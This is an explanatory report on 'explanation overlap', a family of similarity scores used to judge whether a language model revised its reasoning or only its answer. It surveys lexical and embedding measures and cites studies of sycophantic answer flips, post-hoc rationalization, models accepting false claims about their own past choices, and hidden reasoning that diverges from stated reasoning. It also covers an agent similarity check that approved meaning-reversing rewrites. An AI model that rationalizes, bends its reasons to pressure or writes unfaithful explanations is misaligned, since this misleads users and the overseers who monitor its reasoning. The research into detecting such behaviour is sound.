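# Explanation overlap as a measure of whether a language model revises its reasoning or only its answer

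## What explanation overlap is and how it is calculated

Explanation overlap is a score of how similar the wording is between the explanation a language model gives for its original answer to a question and the one it gives for its revised answer. Models such as ChatGPT and Claude explain their answers if a user asks, and they readily change those answers, for instance when the user objects or a document contradicts them. The explanation may then change too, or the model may repeat it almost word for word in support of the opposite conclusion. Some researchers take such repetition as evidence that the model revised only its answer. Critics reply that the score compares wording, and that a model can keep its wording while it changes its reasoning, or the reverse.

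"Explanation overlap" here covers a family of measures. No published paper appears to use the phrase for original and revised explanations, and the studies that compare such texts use their own labels. The closest is "Semantic Overlap", a score that Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* to compare what a model wrote under a neutral prompt with what it wrote when the prompt hinted at an answer.

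In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, for example, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer. In each of two settings, the model also received a claim that Seki was a politician. It accepted the claim in one setting, on the grounds that there might be another man of that name, and rejected it in the other because it conflicted with the model's existing information. Both explanations gave the same three facts: Seki is an astronomer, he co-discovered Comet Ikeya-Seki (1965), and he teaches the guitar. The model also rated its confidence at 4 out of 5 both times. After deleting framing phrases such as "the document says" from both explanations, Jeripity Venkata measured a similarity of 0.916 out of a maximum of 1.

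An *explanation* here means the reasons a model writes for an answer, whether before or after the answer. A *chain of thought* is step-by-step text written before the answer, and both Seki texts are of this kind. A *flip* is a change of answer to the same question. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) writes this condition as y ≠ y′, where y is the answer before an experimenter alters the question or the chain of thought and y′ is the answer afterwards. Its flip rate is the share of cases, at a given strength of alteration, that meet the condition. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) calls the share of changed answers the "revision rate" and distinguishes harmful revisions (correct to wrong) from beneficial ones (wrong to correct). None of these rates involves the explanation. An answer changed because the model identified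 an error in its premises counts the same in a flip rate as one changed only because of pressure, so researchers may want a second measure to distinguish these cases.

An *answer-only change* is a flip in which the reasons for the answer stay the same. A *reasoning revision* is a change in a premise, in a step, or in the weighing of evidence that bears on the answer. Both terms describe the content of an argument, but overlap compares the wording of two explanations, and the score of 0.916 in the Seki case is compatible with either term. Jeripity Venkata reads the two Seki explanations as the same display of knowledge with different attributions at the end. But the sentence that differs is a judgement about whether to trust the claim, and a change in that judgement is a change in the weighing of evidence. On a strict reading of the definition, the model did revise its reasoning, in one sentence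 out of several.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the answer. A model can repeat an unfaithful explanation as easily as a faithful one.

### Four combinations of answer and explanation

A second response falls into one of four classes, depending on whether the answer changes and whether the explanation changes. Each class has a usual interpretation.

| Answer | Explanation | What people usually take it to mean |
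|---|---|---|
| Changed | Nearly the same | Answer-only change: the model swapped the conclusion and kept the reasons |
| Changed | Different | Reasoning revision: new reasons led to a new conclusion |
| Kept | Nearly the same | A stable view, or a second look that did no work |
| Kept | Different | Rewording, a fuller explanation of the same answer, or reasons bent towards some outside cue |

The second row deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because a model may settle on a new answer first and then write reasons to fit it (*post-hoc rationalization*). The new text can then differ from the old as much as it would after a real revision. Feng and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to adopt the opinion of a user or an authority. When a model's reasoning shifted towards the suggested answer on a question with a correct solution, the text often contained faulty logic,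 wrong calculations or invented facts. On questions of opinion, the model tended to leave out the trade-offs and argue one side. Such text may well be new, but that doesn't show that the model had found a better argument.

A method can be intended to change a model's explanation even when the answer stays the same. In *GIER* (2025), a model looks for gaps in its own explanation and rewrites it over several rounds. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with written explanations, the rewriting changed 19 decisions, 7 of them to a correct answer and 12 to an incorrect one. On SciFact, where the initial answers were mostly right, it changed two decisions. In a manual check, the rewritten explanations addressed the gaps the model had listed.

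An explanation that changes while the answer stays the same can also be a sign of a problem. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had language models judge pairs of summaries, one by an older extractive program and one by a language model, and then swapped the labels identifying the source of each summary. They measured how far the judge's explanation shifted when its verdict did not. The summaries were identical in both conditions, so a systematic shift in the explanation towards the false label points to rationalization. Jeripity Venkata also cites experiments in which adversarial changes to the input damaged the reasoning but left the answer intact, and describes this as the reverse of an answer that flips while the reasons stay stable.

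Responses in which little changes are common among large reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that what these models write after reaching an answer is mostly shallow self-monitoring that rarely leads to a substantive revision. When explicitly prompted for richer reflection, however, the models corrected 69.3% of the cases in which self-correction had failed before. High overlap with an unchanged answer may therefore mean either that the model checked its reasons and found them good or that it did not check them.

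### Three designs that produce the two explanations

Discussions of "revised" explanations often group together experiments that obtain the second text in quite different ways. The experiments differ in whether the model wrote the first explanation and whether it had that explanation in its context, and these differences affect what an overlap score can mean.

**Revision within one conversation.** The model answers, receives a challenge or an instruction to check itself, and responds again. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) describes self-correction as a model revisiting its own answer, critiquing or verifying it, and generating a revised response. The correction is "intrinsic" if no feedback comes from outside. This is revision in the ordinary sense, but it makes overlap harder to measure because the old explanation is still in the model's context and the model can copy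 from it. Copying raises the overlap score whether or not the reasoning has changed.

The wording of the instruction can also affect overlap, because a model is more likely to reuse its earlier text when asked to correct it than when asked to answer the question afresh. Simply asking a model to reconsider can change many answers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that GPT-4o changed more than a third of its answers on reconsideration without any information from other models, so a study needs a baseline before it attributes a flip to a challenge.

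Explanations can be compared across parallel sessions, in which the model answers the same question under different prompts and never sees its other responses. Feng and colleagues put each question in a neutral form, in a form where the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer might be ..."), and in a form where the suggestion comes from a Stanford professor. They used about 3,100 questions with correct answers and about as many without, and had the models always pick the most probable next word, so that random variation would not be mistaken for an effect of the suggestion. Tapwal and colleagues gave their judges no labels, true labels, inverted labels or uninformative badges, and added a condition in which true labels followed inverted ones. Except in that last condition, which is closer to a conversation, the responses are independent attempts, so a high overlap score cannot come from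 copying an earlier response. It can still come from the shared question and the model's stable knowledge of the topic.

In **a second pass over a response shown as someone else's**, the model receives the text under review as external input, for example inside a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) places the same kind of error either in the model's own output or in a user's message, and compares how often the model corrects it. Its evaluation form records separately whether the final answer is right and whether the reasoning is right, a distinction that a flip rate doesn't make. The "blind spot" in the benchmark's subtitle refers to models correcting an error in a user's message but not the same error in their own output. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open-source models without special training in reasoning.

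In this third arrangement, the experimenter may have supplied the original explanation. If the model repeats it, the overlap shows only that the model accepted the text, not whether it kept its own reasons. *Cross-Context Review* proposes a variant in which the model wrote the text but reviews it in a new session, where nothing identifies the text as its own.

The Seki flip compares parallel sessions, although it looks like a revision within a conversation. One setting was a three-turn conversation made up of the question, the model's answer and the contradicting claim. The answer gave no reasons, and Jeripity Venkata had inserted it from an earlier experiment with the same models. The other setting was a single prompt that told the model to rely on its own knowledge. The similarity of 0.916 is between the explanations from these two settings, and the model never read an old explanation to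 decide what to keep.

### Measures that compare words

*Excision Score* (Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues, 2025) sorts the usual measures of textual similarity into lexical measures, which compare collections of words or short word sequences, edit-based measures, which count changes, and semantic measures, which try to compare meaning. Researchers have long applied several of these to explanations. According to *Explanations explained* (Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues, 2025), they traditionally compared a model's explanation with a human-written reference and treated closeness as quality. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) still does this, comparing rationales that models wrote for changes in Romanian law with the official ones and reporting nine measures side by side. When an original explanation is compared with a revised one, there is no reference, and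 a high score is neither good nor bad in itself.

The simplest measure is word-set overlap, or the *Jaccard* similarity. Let A be the set of distinct words in the original and B the set of distinct words in the revision. The score is the number of words in both sets divided by the number of words in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Explanation overlap ranges from 0 to 1. Word order and repetition don't affect it, so "the train leaves at 3 and arrives at 5" and "the train arrives at 3 and leaves at 5" have an overlap of 1.0.

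*ROUGE-L* takes order into account. It looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest run of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the original has m words and the revision n, then LCS/m is the share of the original that survives (recall) and LCS/n is the share of the revision that was already there (precision). Their harmonic mean, known as F1, simplifies to

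ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

The two train sentences above have nine words each and a longest common subsequence of seven ("the train at 3 and at 5"), so their ROUGE-L score is 14/18, or 0.778. The swap lowers the score, but ROUGE-L gives "not" the same weight as "the" and counts a synonym as a complete mismatch. *Mask-to-Correct+* (2026), a system for repairing false claims, uses ROUGE-L to favour corrections that keep most of the original claim. A high score there indicates a careful edit, while in a test for answer-only changes it would be a sign of too little revision.

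*Edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) counts these edits in characters, but they can also be counted in words. Ten edits change a sentence much more than an essay, so the *edit distance ratio* divides the distance by a measure of length, commonly the length of the longer text. Subtracting the ratio from 1 gives a similarity score. Like ROUGE-L, this measure doesn't account for synonyms or for how important a word is. It also counts a moved sentence as text deleted in one place and inserted in another, even though changing the order of two independent reasons doesn't change the argument.

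### A worked example

The explanation "the train leaves at 3 and takes 2 hours so it arrives at 5" could be revised in three ways. Version A corrects a premise and updates the answer to match: the train "takes 4 hours so it arrives at 7". Version B changes only the answer, which then doesn't follow from the premises: the train "takes 2 hours so it arrives at 7". Version C restates the old reasoning and answer in new words: "departure is 3 add a two hour trip arrival 5".

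| Compared with the original | What changed | ROUGE-L | Jaccard | 1 − edit distance ratio (in words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | A premise and the answer | 0.857 | 0.733 | 0.857 |
| Version B | The answer only | 0.929 | 0.857 | 0.929 |
| Version C | The wording only | 0.167 | 0.095 | 0.143 |

The original and version A have 14 words each and share 12 of them in order, so ROUGE-L is 24/28. Each text has 13 distinct words, since "at" occurs twice. The two texts have 11 distinct words in common out of 15 in total, so the Jaccard similarity is 11/15. Version B differs from the original in one word, so its ROUGE-L is 26/28 and its Jaccard similarity is 12/14. Version C has 10 words and shares only "3" and "5" with the original, because "two" does not match "2" and "hour" does not match "hours". Its ROUGE-L is 4/24 and its Jaccard similarity is 2/21. A similarity score based on character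 edit distance would be even higher for A and B, at 0.966 and 0.983, because each correction replaces a single digit in a string of 58 characters.

This ranking would mislead a reader who wants to detect revised reasoning. Version C, which only paraphrases the original reasoning, scores as the most revised by a wide margin, and the one real revision scores close to the version that changed only the answer. Version C is an extreme paraphrase, and a model that repeats itself in conversation will often stay closer to its first wording. But the score alone can't distinguish a paraphrase from a new argument.

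A and B score close together partly because the answer is part of the text, and any flip has to change the answer. When the concluding clause is removed from the original, A and B, nine words remain in each. Version A then scores 16/18, or 0.889, while version B scores exactly 1.0 because its remaining text is identical to the original's, as expected of an answer-only change. Jeripity Venkata took a step in this direction when preparing the texts by deleting references to the conversation ("you mentioned"), to the document and to the model's own knowledge ("based on my knowledge"), since these vary with the prompt regardless of the argument. A study that leaves such phrases in will report lower overlap for reasons unrelated to the facts under discussion.

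Length is a harder problem to fix. Changing one word in a 200-word explanation still gives a ROUGE-L score of 398/400, or 0.995, even if the whole argument depends on that word. Gruzinov and colleagues make the general point that if the edited part of a text stays the same size while the shared part grows, ROUGE, normalized edit similarity and the other common pairwise scores all approach 1, no matter how bad the edit is. They cite an earlier benchmark on factual updates, in which a baseline that copied the source text unchanged got a ROUGE score of 77.4 out of 100.

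To measure the effect, they checked how well each similarity score predicted whether model-written repairs of faulty programs passed their tests. They then added the same 2,000 to 3,000 random characters to the start of every version of a program. The correlation between normalized edit similarity and passing the tests fell from about 0.51 to about 0.40. Stretching the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1 would not restore the correlation, because linear rescaling does not change it.

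The Excision Score deletes whatever the original document, the reference correction and the model's correction have in common, and compares only the rest. This method needs three texts, but explanation overlap has only two, the original explanation and the revised one. Deleting everything they share leaves no common material to score, so someone has to read the remainder and judge whether it matters.

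### Embedding similarity and negation

*Embedding similarity* is an attempt to do better on cases like version C. An encoder, a neural network trained for the purpose, turns each text into a vector, that is, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related content receive vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

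Jeripity Venkata calculated the 0.916 for the Seki pair this way, using the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and checked his overall results with ROUGE-L. Feng and colleagues used all-mpnet-base-v2 for their Semantic Overlap. Paraphrasing lowers the cosine less than it lowers a count of shared words. But Zaninello and colleagues note that the cosine measures how closely two texts are related and is insensitive to what is new in one of them. Adding a premise on the same topic may hardly change it.

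Negation is the obvious test, because in many flips the decisive difference between the two explanations is a denial, such as "does not fit the known facts" in place of "fits the known facts". In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used the same encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, to compare several sentences with "Global warming is real". The contradiction "Global warming is a hoax" received a similarity of 0.81, slightly higher than the 0.78 for the emphatic agreement "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

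The same encoder did badly on NevIR, a retrieval benchmark in which a model must correctly rank two documents for each of two queries that differ by a negation. It got 8.1% of the pairs right, compared with 25% for random guessing. An encoder that ranks the documents the same way for both queries would be expected to score below chance. After further training on sentences with negations and hedges ("probably", "it is unclear if"), the encoder's score rose to 40.6%, and the similarity for the hoax sentence fell to 0.39.

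Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, ran a broader comparison. One example paired the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and a plain negation. Eight of nine encoders rated the negation as closer to the headline than the paraphrase was, and the ninth rated the two equal. The encoders did better over a full dataset. Where human raters had judged two sentences nearly equivalent, the encoders rated the true paraphrase closer than the negation in 77% of cases on average. Where the raters had found the sentences roughly similar, with some differences in content, the negation came out closer about half the time. With unrelated sentences, the negation was closer in over 99% of cases, which is reasonable because a sentence and its negation share a topic. Cao concludes that these encoders prioritize topic and syntax over negation.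 *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) reports a similar result from a smaller check, in which one of the encoders Cao tested still rated a reference answer and its negation as highly similar.

Work on encoders that link text to sounds or images suggests why. In *The Sound of Absence* (2026), negating a sound moved one model's text embedding only 12% as far as replacing it with another sound did. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that the word "not" leaves a consistent trace in an image-and-text encoder's vectors, equal to 31% of a vector's length, and attributed the problem to how similarity scoring uses the vectors. Cao's remedy is based on the same assumption, since it gives more weight to the dimensions that respond to negation and leaves the encoder unchanged. All these tests used short texts, mostly single sentences.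 A full explanation contains many more words about the topic, so a single "not" probably affects the cosine even less.

Comparing scores across studies also requires care because the scales differ. Tapwal and colleagues report a distance, (1 − cos)/2, where 0 means identical. The Seki pair would score 0.042 on that scale. Even plain cosines depend on the encoder. For sentence pairs that human raters considered almost wholly dissimilar, most of the encoders in Cao's comparison gave values between 0.2 and 0.8, while the E5 series gave values between 0.6 and 1. A similarity of 0.85 between unrelated sentences would therefore be unusual under most of these encoders but ordinary under E5.

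## The case that high overlap reveals an answer-only change

Suppose a model writes the same explanation, word for word, on two occasions, and ends with "yes" the first time and "no" the second. The explanation cannot account for the different answers, because it did not change. The difference came from the wording of the prompt, a random draw when the model picked its words, or a process inside the model that the explanation leaves out. So the explanation is at least incomplete, and a reader cannot learn from it why the model answered "yes" rather than "no".

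If a model writes the same explanation before two different answers, a reader who sees the explanation without the answer can only guess which one followed, even if every statement in the explanation is true and relevant. Testing this requires no access to the model's internals, so the argument appeals to anyone who has to monitor a model by reading what it writes.

An incomplete explanation does not by itself establish an answer-only change. Identical texts show that the model wrote the same reasons for both answers, but an answer-only change requires that its actual reasons were also the same. If the model took something new into account without writing it down, its reasoning changed even though its explanation did not.

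The argument also requires both explanations to give the same reasons, and similar text is only a proxy for that. Two explanations can agree in nineteen sentences and differ in the twentieth, which may be the one that determines the answer. A reader given such a pair will win the guessing game. Since models seldom repeat a long explanation exactly, every empirical version of the argument has to substitute high similarity for identity, and most of the disagreement starts there.

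Two responses can give identical reasons and opposite answers without either explanation being misleading, if the evidence is closely balanced. Suppose the considerations in an explanation leave a probability p that the model will answer "yes", and the model draws its answer at random each time. Two independent responses then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 49.5% at p = 0.55 and 9.5% at p = 0.95. In the first case, the explanation could still be an honest account of evenly balanced evidence, despite the frequent disagreement. The argument is therefore strongest when the explanation presents the question as settled, and weaker when it describes the evidence as balanced, because it then omits little more than the random draw.

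### A test on contradicted facts

Jeripity Venkata, whose Seki example opened this report, applied the argument to factual questions where a document contradicts what the model knows. The 200 questions came from PopQA, a set built from Wikidata. Half were about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views and half about those with the fewest. Each question was paired with a false answer of a suitable type, such as another real director for a question about who directed a film. The eight models were GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, and two versions each of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one with hidden reasoning and one without.

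The similarity scores compare responses from the two settings of the Seki example. In one, the user contradicts the model's earlier answer in a conversation. In the other, a single prompt shows the false claim in a document, warns that the document may contain errors, and tells the model to rely on its own knowledge. If a model accepted the claim in one setting and rejected it in the other, the two responses form a flip pair. The results cover only the obscure questions, because only those were used in both settings.

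There were 71 flip pairs, or 19.6% of the pairs available for comparison, which implies about 362 available pairs out of a possible 800. The main analysis excluded responses that hedged or named a third answer. These made up between 22% and 51% of each model's output on the obscure questions.

| Explanations compared | Mean embedding similarity |
|---|---|
| Same question, opposite answers (flip pairs) | 0.784 |
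| Same question, same answer | 0.817 |
| Different questions, same model (500 random pairs) | 0.140 |

The explanations in flip pairs were thus 96% as similar to each other as those in same-answer pairs. The two averages lie about a third of a standard deviation apart (d = 0.34). If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen same-answer pair would score higher than a randomly chosen flip pair only about 60% of the time. The gap was somewhat larger with ROUGE-L (d = 0.45). The similarity of two explanations is therefore a weak indicator of whether the answer flipped.

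Jeripity Venkata explains this by dividing the chain of thought into two parts. Most of the text is a "knowledge display", which recites the model's knowledge of the subject and stays the same because that knowledge does. The small remainder justifies the decision and states a confidence. On the obscure questions, models that rated their confidence lower were more likely to accept the false claim. The practical advice is therefore to monitor confidence and give less weight to the argument.

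Only GPT-4o's explanations showed a statistically reliable drop in similarity when the answer flipped, of 0.132 on 12 flip pairs. Jeripity Venkata read five of these pairs and found that the reasons had changed. GPT-4o stated specific facts in the conversation ("born in Hattfjelldal, Norway"), but when told to use its own knowledge, it said it had none. For the other seven models, the differences ranged from a drop of 0.061 to a rise of 0.047, on 3 to 13 flip pairs each.

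The overall gap of 0.033 is the average of the models' differences, weighted by their number of flip pairs, and GPT-4o accounts for about two thirds of it. The other seven models average a drop of only 0.013. Their explanations hardly depended on the answer, which is closer to what the argument predicts than the pooled figure suggests. But samples this small are also compatible with a real drop. For DeepSeek V3, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 0.11 to a rise of 0.03.

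Three of the models also return the hidden reasoning they produce before their visible response. On flip pairs, this hidden reasoning had a similarity of 0.709, against 0.787 for the stated reasoning. Jeripity Venkata infers that the stated version smooths over differences that the internal process preserves. Testing this inference requires the similarity of hidden reasoning on *same-answer* pairs, which the paper does not report. If that were 0.79, hidden reasoning would change more with the decision than stated reasoning does. If it were 0.74, the drop would be about the same as for stated reasoning, and the lower score would only mean that hidden reasoning varies more from one session to the next. The effect also comes from one model, Gemini, whose hidden reasoning scored 0.139 lower than its stated reasoning, while Claude's scored 0.009 higher.

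### How much the scores can bear

The figure of 96% depends on what score counts as no similarity. Two explanations of unrelated questions already score 0.140, and subtracting this floor from both averages leaves flip pairs with 0.644 of 0.677, or 95%. The correction is small, but the floor is lenient because explanations of different questions are about different people and places. The distance from 0.140 to 0.784 therefore mostly reflects a shared topic. To test the argument, we would need to know how similar two explanations would be if they concerned the same person but gave different reasons.

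Length also matters, because the explanations in flip pairs averaged 185 tokens (words or pieces of words). If a model replaced one 20-token sentence and kept everything else in order, 89% of the text would remain, even if that sentence contained the entire argument for the answer. Retention could therefore be 96% even if the decisive step changed in every pair.

A more specific worry is that deleting framing phrases, such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", can remove the model's reason for its decision. In this experiment, the model chooses between the document and its own knowledge. If it accepts the claim in one response because of the document, and rejects it in another because of its own knowledge, deleting those phrases can reduce two different reasons to the same recital of facts. The paper reports similarities only for texts after deletion, so readers can't tell how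 much of the 0.784 similarity the deletion produced.

A reader with the answers covered could easily guess them from the Seki pair, because the two explanations have different closing sentences. The pair's overlap score is 0.916, and only 23 of the 71 flip pairs scored 0.85 or more. Claude ran at temperature 1, which means it sampled its words at random according to their probability, so some of its flips may have had nothing to do with the difference between the prompts.

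Jeripity Venkata's search for mismatches supports the same conclusion. Among 2,263 responses that accepted the false claim, the search confirmed only one in which the reasoning concluded that the document was wrong but the answer followed it anyway. If models were changing their answers without changing their arguments, such contradictions should be common. Evidently, the few words that change between the two explanations are usually enough to make the argument match the answer.

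A defender of the measure can grant that the closing sentences differ and still point out that neither Seki text explains why a second man of that name was a serious possibility in one session and not in the other. Both texts give the same facts, which favour neither ending. On this view, the last sentence only restates the answer as a reason, and the explanation leaves out what decided between the two answers. That seems right for the Seki pair, but it supports only the conclusion that the explanation is incomplete. That conclusion also depends on reading the two texts, since a score of 0.916 could not have established it.

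We also know part of what was left out in this study. One prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned it about the document, and the other did neither. A sensible person might well answer those two requests differently based on the same facts. The two responses also come from separate sessions, so the results show how similar a model's explanations are under two instructions, but don't directly measure what it keeps when it revises.

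The gap between 0.784 and 0.817 can also be read as evidence against the paper's headline claim. It is statistically significant (p = 0.010), so explanations did, on average, change more when the answer changed. The explanations were still highly similar, and how much the difference matters depends on whether the small part that changed was essential to the reasoning.

The paper is a preprint by one author, who promises to release the data and code on publication. Its reference list credits three works to an author called "Others", apparently a placeholder. It also gives the number of responses that accepted the false claim as 2,763 in one sentence and 2,263 in another; its table adds up to 2,263. None of this shows that the similarity scores are wrong, but they are the only direct test of the argument described here and have not yet been independently checked.

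### Edits between successive attempts

Researchers who train models to correct themselves compare a first and a second attempt for a different purpose, to see whether the model revised anything at all. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash competition mathematics problems and then asked it to find and fix any error in its solution, without saying whether there was one. They divided the edit distance between the two solutions by their combined length. (On that scale two equally long texts with nothing in common score 0.5, if replacing a word counts as one edit, so the values do not match a ratio based on the longer text.)

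The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution, and its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% between attempts. Kumar and colleagues then fine-tuned it on examples of its own errors followed by corrections. The resulting models often made no edits. One version, whose training data also included correct solutions followed by correct solutions, scored 55.0% on both attempts and changed no answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong. They call this "behavior collapse", in which the model learns to write its best first attempt and then leaves it unchanged. To prevent this, they developed a training method called SCoRe. It first trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's, then gives extra reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one. The SCoRe-trained model's accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second.

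When the answer also stays the same, near-identical text is good evidence that the model revised nothing. This inference is safer than the one from flip pairs, where the answer changed, but it can't reveal an answer-only change. Large edits are not a reliable sign of successful revision either, since the untrained model changed more of its text and made its answers worse.

One of Kumar and colleagues' worked examples is a flip that counts against the measure. The problem gives a number n that leaves remainder 2 on division by 7 and asks for the remainder of (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6). In both attempts, the model substitutes in the same way and reaches 4 · 6 · 8. In the first, it multiplies this out to 192 and wrongly gives the remainder as 1. In the second, it replaces the 8 with its own remainder, 1, gets 24, and correctly answers 3. The model fixed the step that was wrong even though most of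 the text is identical, so inferring an answer-only change from the high overlap would be a mistake here.

A year later, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, found that a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, barely changed its programs when asked to correct them. In 93% of the cases where the second program was wrong, the edit distance ratio between the two programs was at most 0.05, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Counting only wrong second programs raises both percentages, because that group includes every faulty program a model left unchanged. The contrast between the models still holds, because the same selection applies to both.

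Cho and colleagues suspected that SCoRe's training method broke down on the small model because the two attempts overlapped so much. The method penalises changes to the first attempt, so if the second is nearly a copy, the penalty also limits changes to the second. To test this, they fine-tuned a version of Qwen to produce second attempts that differed from the first, and with this version the training no longer collapsed. The experiment shows that overlap between attempts can disrupt training, whatever it reveals about reasoning.

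Some newer models still show this kind of inertia. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure. On two sets of programming problems, 48% of the revised programs from Qwen3 Coder Flash were identical to the program that had just failed. The share was 6% for DeepSeek V3.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted an unchanged program. The behaviour therefore depends heavily on the model, much as the drop in similarity did in Jeripity Venkata's data.

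Neither programming study measures explanation overlap. Yen and colleagues told the models to return only code, so the text compared was the answer itself. An unchanged program shows that the model did not act on the feedback, but it does not show whether the model considered the feedback and found nothing to fix.

Their wider analysis also contains a case in which the wording changed but the reason did not. DeepSeek V4 Pro was playing a strength coach for women when a user who played on a men's netball team asked for a training plan. It correctly refused, but the grading criteria required it to give the user's gender as the reason. Over five attempts it reworded the refusal but kept citing the netball team. An overlap score would have fallen with each rewording, even though neither the decision nor the reason for it changed. Such failures were not rare. Yen and colleagues used a Claude model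 to annotate 842 revisions across four benchmarks, and it judged that 22% addressed none of the feedback, though this count also includes the programs that came back unchanged.

### Choice blindness

Psychologists have made a related argument about people. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson proposed that people have little direct access to the causes of their own choices, and that the reasons they report are plausible theories about themselves. This was hard to test because nobody knew what a genuine report of a reason should look like. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to obtain reports that could not be genuine accounts of the choice the person had made.

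They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the fifteen trials he used a card trick to hand over the *other* photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26% by any measure, including interviews afterwards. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had not made. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that the interviews confirmed the effect was real, and that participants were not merely afraid to say something odd was going on.

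Raters who did not know which reports followed a swap scored them all for emotional engagement, detail and certainty, and found no difference. If people explain a choice they never made the same way they explain one they did make, perhaps they also construct the reasons for their real choices afterwards. Johansson and colleagues call this a "radical reading" and do not commit to it. Their data also count against its most sweeping form, because some participants' reports carried traces of the actual choice. These participants named features that only the original face had, such as a smile when the photograph in hand showed a solemn woman. Others named features that only the swapped-in face had, and so must have composed the reason on the spot.

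The follow-up is the closest precedent for an overlap measure. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) collected new reports from 80 people and compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of undetected swaps. They counted features such as hedges, pauses, laughter, nouns, adjectives, pronouns and tenses. Their summary lists 47 comparisons, covering 24 measures, nearly all for both short and long reports. Two were significant at the 5% level. In the long reports, people explaining a real choice used slightly more nouns (8.9% of words against 7.8%) and more positive adjectives (4.7% against 3.7%).

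On average, chance alone would produce about two such results in 47 comparisons. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 reports, and neither survives a Bonferroni correction, which tightens the threshold in proportion to the number of tests. The same kind of word counts showed more than twenty differences between men's and women's reports, so the measures were sensitive enough to detect some differences.

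Johansson and colleagues also used latent semantic analysis, a forerunner of today's text embeddings. It places words in a 150-dimensional space according to which words they appear with in a large body of text, and represents each report by the average position of its words. This method also separated men's reports from women's. Across all their methods, they report very few differences between explanations of real and swapped choices. They concede that failing to find a difference cannot prove that none exists.

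The parallel with language models is loose. The psychologists found that two groups of reports were alike in style, but they did not find one person giving the same reasons for opposite choices. When a participant praised the dark hair of a woman she had passed over a moment earlier, the content of her explanation had changed to suit the new outcome. Choice blindness therefore supports the suspicion that fluent, confident reasons may have played no part in a decision, but it doesn't support using unchanged wording to identify such reasons.

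Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to language models. The task was to compare pairs of chatbot responses, which AI companies have human raters do to train their models. Fifty people did the task first and failed to notice 91% of 200 swaps. Then fifteen models each judged 200 pairs and gave their reasons. The experimenter congratulated them on preferring the response they had rejected and asked them to elaborate. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false attribution in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

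When the first turn contained only a choice and no reasons, DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting the false attribution rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also became significantly easier to mislead. Six models still rejected it almost every time. The earlier explanation therefore seems to anchor some models, which is one more reason to expect high overlap when a model revises within a conversation.

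Wu classified whether each model accepted the attribution but did not score how similar its two explanations were. In one printed exchange, DeepSeek-V3 first preferred response B for trying to steer the discussion towards a solution, and called response A unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred A, it praised A as direct and focused and dismissed B as a confusing tangent. The responses had not changed, and the only new information was a false claim about the model's own choice. Because the model gave new reasons for the opposite verdict, its two explanations would probably have had a low overlap score, and the exchange would have been misclassified as a revision of reasoning.

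## The case that overlap measures wording, not reasoning

The main objection to explanation overlap starts from the fact that a sentence's importance to an argument has little to do with its length. If an explanation depends on a single figure, correcting that figure revises the reasoning but leaves most of the text unchanged. Anyone who relies on the overlap score will overlook the correction, an error called a *missed revision*. The opposite error, a *spurious revision*, occurs when a model rewords its old argument, or writes a new one without having found any fault in the old, and a reader takes the low score to mean that the model changed its mind. Versions A and C of the train example showed both errors.

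### Small edits that change the argument

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined software that depends on this kind of score. Some AI agents include an automatic check that embeds two texts and compares their cosine similarity with a fixed threshold. One such check, a "drift guard" in a working system, is meant to flag rewritten instructions that no longer mean the same as the original. It accepts any pair with a similarity of 0.60 or more. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it accepted them all because none scored below 0.832. One rewrite, which scored 0.9608, changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer it.

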